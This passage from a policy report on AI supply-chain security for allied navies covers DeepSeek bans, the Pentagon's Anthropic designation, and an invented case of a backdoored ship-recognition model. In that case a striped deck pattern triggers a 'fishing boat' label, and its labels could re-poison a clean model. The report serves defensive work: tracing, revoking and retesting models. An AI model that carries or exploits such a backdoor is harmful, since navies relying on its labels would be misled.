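These policies differ most over whether a government may treat an ally, or an ally's suppliers, as a possible attacker. Supporters of a shared platform usually assume that the host is friendly and focus on outside attackers. Supporters of European systems think the events of 2025 and 2026 have disproved that assumption. Common evidence standards can work under either view, but the required evidence changes. A signed declaration and A's own accreditation may be enough if D trusts A's government, but not if D suspects it, because both come from A.

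American law mostly leaves the question open. Section 1532 of the same act restricts AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but not from allies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon has also designated an American company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic has challenged the decision in court. Suppliers in allied countries therefore cannot assume they are exempt from the same designation.

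An ally named as a threat might stop sharing altogether. The five nations could avoid accusing anyone by applying the same tests to every model, including their own. D would then test A's model because someone might have bribed a labeller or broken into the contractor's computers, without anyone having to discuss A's government. This is a sensible compromise, and the same tests would also catch some tampering by a hostile government. It fails where the evidence depends on the owner's cooperation, because a government that had ordered a backdoor would also decide which records the inspectors saw.

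## Removing a compromised or banned component from a system in use

In this invented example, the five nations test nation A's model, find nothing wrong and approve it. On 20 September, the publisher of the base model announces that a former employee planted a backdoor in it, which makes it label any vessel with a certain striped pattern on its deck as a fishing boat. Nation A has built every monthly release since January on that base model, so the backdoor may be in every copy the navies run.

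### Tracing the affected versions

If the nations have kept their build attestations, finding the affected versions is mostly routine. An analyst starts a list with the base model's hash, 41ac. On each pass, the analyst looks for attestations that include a listed hash as an input and adds the hashes of their outputs to the list. The search ends when a pass adds no new hashes.

| Pass | What the analyst finds | New files |
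|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nation A's fine-tuned models | 9 |
| 2 | The contractor's compressed models | 9 |
| 3 | The five nations' adapters, and the models D merged for its patrol vessel | 45 + 9 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 |

The nine monthly releases, with ten deployable versions each, make 90 approved versions, of which the latest 30 are still in use. The nations should withdraw all 90, because a technician might otherwise reinstall an old one when the current one stops working. The adapters contain none of the base model's weights, but their owners trained them to work with a backdoored model and will have to train new ones for its replacement.

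The search stops wherever a record is missing. Suppose nation E's technicians merged adapters into the models on four patrol boats and never signed the results. The hashes of those four models match nothing on the list, so E has to copy the files off the boats and compare their weights with the base model's. Nation A may have used a fine-tuned model in a secret project, and its partners have to trust A to search its own archive because they cannot.

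### Warning, revoking and replacing

The warning to partners should go out the same day, with the 72 hashes and an instruction to stop using those files. The striped pattern needs more care, because analysts need it to search old pictures for ships that exploited the backdoor, but anyone else who learns it could paint it on a ship while some vessels still run the old model. The nations could send the hashes over an ordinary channel and the pattern over a classified one. They should also warn everyone who received reports based on the labels, because a frigate that the model labelled a fishing boat in May may still be recorded that way in their files.

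To remove the backdoored model, the nations sign a new list of approved versions that omits all 90, and every computer that receives the list refuses the old files. Nobody stole the publisher's key, and revoking it would not remove the model from D's patrol vessel, because the merged file there has only D's signature. A vessel without a satellite link will not receive the list. If it loaded September's release on the 6th and releases expire after 60 days, it could keep using the backdoored model until 5 November unless somebody reaches the crew by radio.

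Going back one version, the usual remedy for a bad update, does not work here because August's release has the same parent as September's. The last release with a different parent dates from December, when A was still using the publisher's previous base model. That release is safe only if the dishonest employee had no access to that base model. Otherwise the nations could use another company's model, such as the second recogniser that E could buy for comparison, or go back to human analysts. At 30 seconds a picture, 2,000 pictures a day would take just under 17 hours, or about a day's work for two people. The patrol vessel has no analysts to spare, so its crew would have to rely on radar and binoculars.

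Replacing the model means repeating the whole chain. If A needs three weeks to fine-tune a new base model, the contractor one week to compress it, the five nations two weeks to train adapters and two more to test, and the accreditation authority four weeks, the new system is ready after 12 weeks, in mid-December. The steps can hardly overlap, because most need the previous step's file. Meanwhile, the authority could grant the December release a limited approval with an end date.

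Retesting is easier now that the trigger is known. D can paste the striped pattern onto 300 pictures of warships and run them through the new model. If the pattern never changes a label, D can be 95% confident that it works on fewer than 1% of such pictures. The test does not cover other triggers, so D should also check that the new base model does not share a parent model with the old one.

### Descendants, stored labels and hidden calls

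The list of 72 files omits some places where the backdoor could be. For example, Nation E may have distilled a small model for its drones from the shared service. If E's attestation lists only "images and labels" as inputs, the search will miss the drone model. That model may have inherited the backdoor, particularly if striped ships appeared in its training images.

Nation C's archive, which receives 2,000 pictures a day, has collected about 520,000 labels since January, and A may want to use them to train the replacement. If nobody has painted the pattern on a ship yet, those labels contain only the old model's ordinary mistakes. But if an attack has taken place, the archive contains pictures of striped warships labelled as fishing boats, the same kind of example a poisoner would add to the training data. A could then accidentally train the backdoor into a clean base model. A should therefore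 discard every label the affected models produced, which it can do only if the archive records who or what wrote each label.

A program may also use the model without its users knowing. For example, software that C bought to manage port traffic might query the shared service for each ship's type but show only the predicted arrival time. C can find these queries in its server logs, but not if the software company runs its own copy of the model. Purchasing rules do not always require sellers to disclose such use. The American government's central buying agency introduced a contract clause for language models in October 2026. It applies only if the model is a material feature of the purchase, not an incidental function, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

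### Section 1532 and the DeepSeek orders

A government that bans a company's AI has to decide which derived models the ban covers. Section 1532 of the American defence authorisation act for 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days from 18 December 2025 to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. It also barred contractors from using such AI in their work for the Pentagon. The section's text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, is narrower than the Congressional Research Service's summary, which describes a ban on AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally.

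The automatic ban covers AI developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer, or any entity that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least a 20% stake in. For other companies that are based in or controlled by the four countries, or that appear on either of two American government lists, the Secretary of Defense only has to "consider" issuing guidance. If the Secretary decides that such a company's AI is a security risk and issues guidance against it, contractors have to stop using it too.

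The ban extends to "successor artificial intelligence" that the named companies develop, but the section does not define "successor" or mention models that other companies fine-tune, merge or distil from DeepSeek's. A contractor could argue that an American company developed the fine-tuned version, and a prosecutor could answer that nearly all the weights are DeepSeek's work. The law firm Freshfields expects the phrase to raise complex questions and warns that a false certificate of compliance could bring a fraud claim (*AI Supply Chain and Security*, 2026). A cautious contractor would therefore treat a fine-tuned DeepSeek model as banned.

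The Secretary can waive the ban case by case on four grounds: scientifically valid research; evaluation, training, testing or analysis for national security; counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities; and mission-critical functions. Each waiver requires steps to reduce the risk. The grounds are broad enough to cover most military uses, so the waiver process mainly ensures that a senior official approves each exception.

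Intelligence agencies have a separate rule. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* refers to the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service. It is unclear whether this wording covers DeepSeek's open weights running inside another company's program.

The Department of Homeland Security went further in an order for civilian agencies dated 24 July 2026. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that agencies must also remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry, including into their subcontractors' products, and report anything they find within three business days.

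| Model | Section 1532 (Pentagon) | July order (civilian agencies) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own models, old and new | Banned | Banned |
| Another company's fine-tuned version | Not settled by the text | Agencies must remove it |
| A new model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Not settled by the text | Depends on what "implementations" means |
| A model from another Chinese company | Banned only if the Secretary issues guidance | Outside the order, unless built with DeepSeek |

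The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have also issued exclusion orders, but Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the civilian order is broader. A company that sells the same fine-tuned model to a civilian agency and to the Pentagon may therefore have to withdraw it from the civilian agency but not from the Pentagon.

The broader wording suits a backdoor better, because a backdoor can pass to models derived from the compromised one, but it is also much harder to comply with. A contractor can look up who sold it a product, but often not which models the seller used to build it. Distillation makes those models even harder to identify. In September three American agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal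 Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If companies copy each other's models this way, a contractor can infer little from a product's name and country about which models were used to train it.

### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 contractors also had to check their systems for an American company's model. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defence Secretary Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes,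 and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
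| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck it down | 25 September: upheld it, 2–1 |

The government argued that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas mission, which led officials and a prime contractor to wonder whether the company might "cause their software to stop working". Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful uses creates operational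 uncertainty.

Anthropic replied that its limits were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce, and that it did not consider Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic would probably win and suspended both the designation under section 3252 and the February directives. The appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation, but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

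In her final judgment, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin examined the Pentagon's technical claim. The four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons relied on Anthropic having backdoor access to deployed models. By August the government had abandoned that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was a lack of trust, based largely on Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech, that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

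A week later, on 3 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). This was true of the section 4713 designation, which Lin's judgment had not removed.

The appeals court then upheld that designation. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" it, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson dissented, writing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the verbs around it do. She warned that the government could otherwise exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked.

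Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, so Morse predicts that it will probably rehear this one (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, contractors have to treat the section 4713 ban as in force.

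Lin's finding on access is the most useful for security because it separates what a supplier does before delivery from what it can do afterwards. A supplier that trains a model can shape its behaviour, openly or with a backdoor, but it cannot change the delivered copy during an operation if it cannot reach that copy. In its reading of "manipulate", the appeals court treats shaping a model before delivery and changing it afterwards as the same risk.

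### How contractors looked for Claude

The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended around 30 August if it began with the designation. There is little public evidence of how they did this, and most of it comes from law firms. Contractors received varying requests to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. The *National Law Review* could not say whether the ban covers an accounting tool built on Claude that only indirectly supports a contract, or Claude inside another company's software. It expected some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely because the ban's limits were so uncertain.

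In the California case, the government described a much smaller ban than Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government conceded that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. It also conceded that, under section 3252, they could use Claude to write software for a military system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. Code written by Claude could therefore remain in a system after Claude was removed, which would be a serious gap if the worry were a real backdoor that made the model write insecure code.

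The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" rather than take on the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. This is reasonable for an organisation without a dependency graph, but it removes harmless uses along with risky ones. A clean break can also be premature. On 3 April, five weeks after the president's order, the civilian buying agency restored Anthropic's models because of the March ruling. Agencies that had kept their settings and test results could go back to Claude with little work.

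Neither the Pentagon nor its contractors appear to have published how many systems used Claude, how they found those systems, or whether the replacement models passed the same tests. No ally seems to have published an account either. The episode is good evidence that people struggle to define what a ban covers, but it reveals almost nothing about how well they can trace a model once they have settled the ban's scope.

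### Suppliers and governments that can withdraw a model

How quickly a supplier can change or withdraw a model depends on how the model is delivered. Claude Gov ran on other companies' platforms, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it. By contrast, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June, the company could switch off two models worldwide because they ran on servers it controlled. An online supplier can also replace a model with a newer one, leaving the customer with test results for the old version.

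Updates are a risk even when a model runs on the customer's own computers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. The *National Law Review* points out that this reasoning could apply to anyone who updates software or can cut off a customer for not paying. The reasoning is technically sound, and nation D should apply it to nation C, but it is a weak reason to ban one supplier because it fits nearly all of them. D can reduce the risk by refusing automatic updates and testing each new version before installing it, although it will then wait longer for security fixes.

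A government can ban a supplier's model or force the supplier to change it. In February Hegseth threatened either to ban Anthropic or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. A foreign navy using an American model could therefore lose it, or receive a version changed to suit the US government, against the supplier's wishes.

### Local copies, escrow and a second supplier

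A navy can prepare for a supplier's withdrawal by keeping its own copy of the model. Storing the ship model costs almost nothing. Each monthly release takes 1.2 gigabytes at full precision and 0.3 compressed, so three years of releases in both forms take 54 gigabytes, plus space for the adapters. A large language model also needs expensive graphics chips, and its supplier may refuse to hand over the weights. A local copy keeps working after the supplier leaves, but it does not help against a backdoor in the model because the copy contains it too.

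Under an escrow agreement, a neutral party holds the supplier's files and releases them to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as bankruptcy or withdrawal of the service. The customer pays a fee and should also pay for regular trials, since the weights may not run without the right software and settings. Escrow suits a supplier that will not share its weights in normal times. It protects the customer least against a government, which can forbid the release, especially if the agent is in the supplier's country. There appears to be no public case of an armed force recovering an AI model this way.

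A second supplier is the only one of the three that helps against both withdrawal and a backdoor, if the two models do not share a parent model. It is also the most expensive. In an invented budget, a second ship recogniser costs nation D €2 million a year and shortens an outage from 84 days to four. If each day without the model costs €200,000 in extra patrol flights, the second model saves €16 million per outage. It pays for itself if such outages happen more than once every eight years.

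| Option | Main costs | Helps if the supplier withdraws | Helps against a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy | Storage, and chips for large models | Yes | Only if an older copy is clean |
| Escrow | Agent's fee and regular trials | Yes, unless a government blocks the release | No |
| Second supplier | Another licence, more training and testing | Yes, unless one government controls both suppliers | Yes, if the models are unrelated |

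Real platforms cost far more. On 27 November Poland agreed to buy Palantir's Maven Smart System for about $300 million over five years, or $60 million a year. The defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, and that no European company offered the same capabilities. Banner & Backbone's newsletter about Palantir, *This Week in Palantalk*, argues that local servers do not settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year. If the minister is right, Poland could not buy an equivalent second platform from a European company. It could still keep separate models and trained analysts for its most critical tasks.

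Local copies of every release and one unrelated recogniser are probably enough for the five nations. Every few months, they should switch off the shared model and run the unrelated one for a day. This would show whether the adapters, label lists and crews can cope with the change. It would also reveal any program that has been calling the shared model without anyone's knowledge, because that program would stop working.
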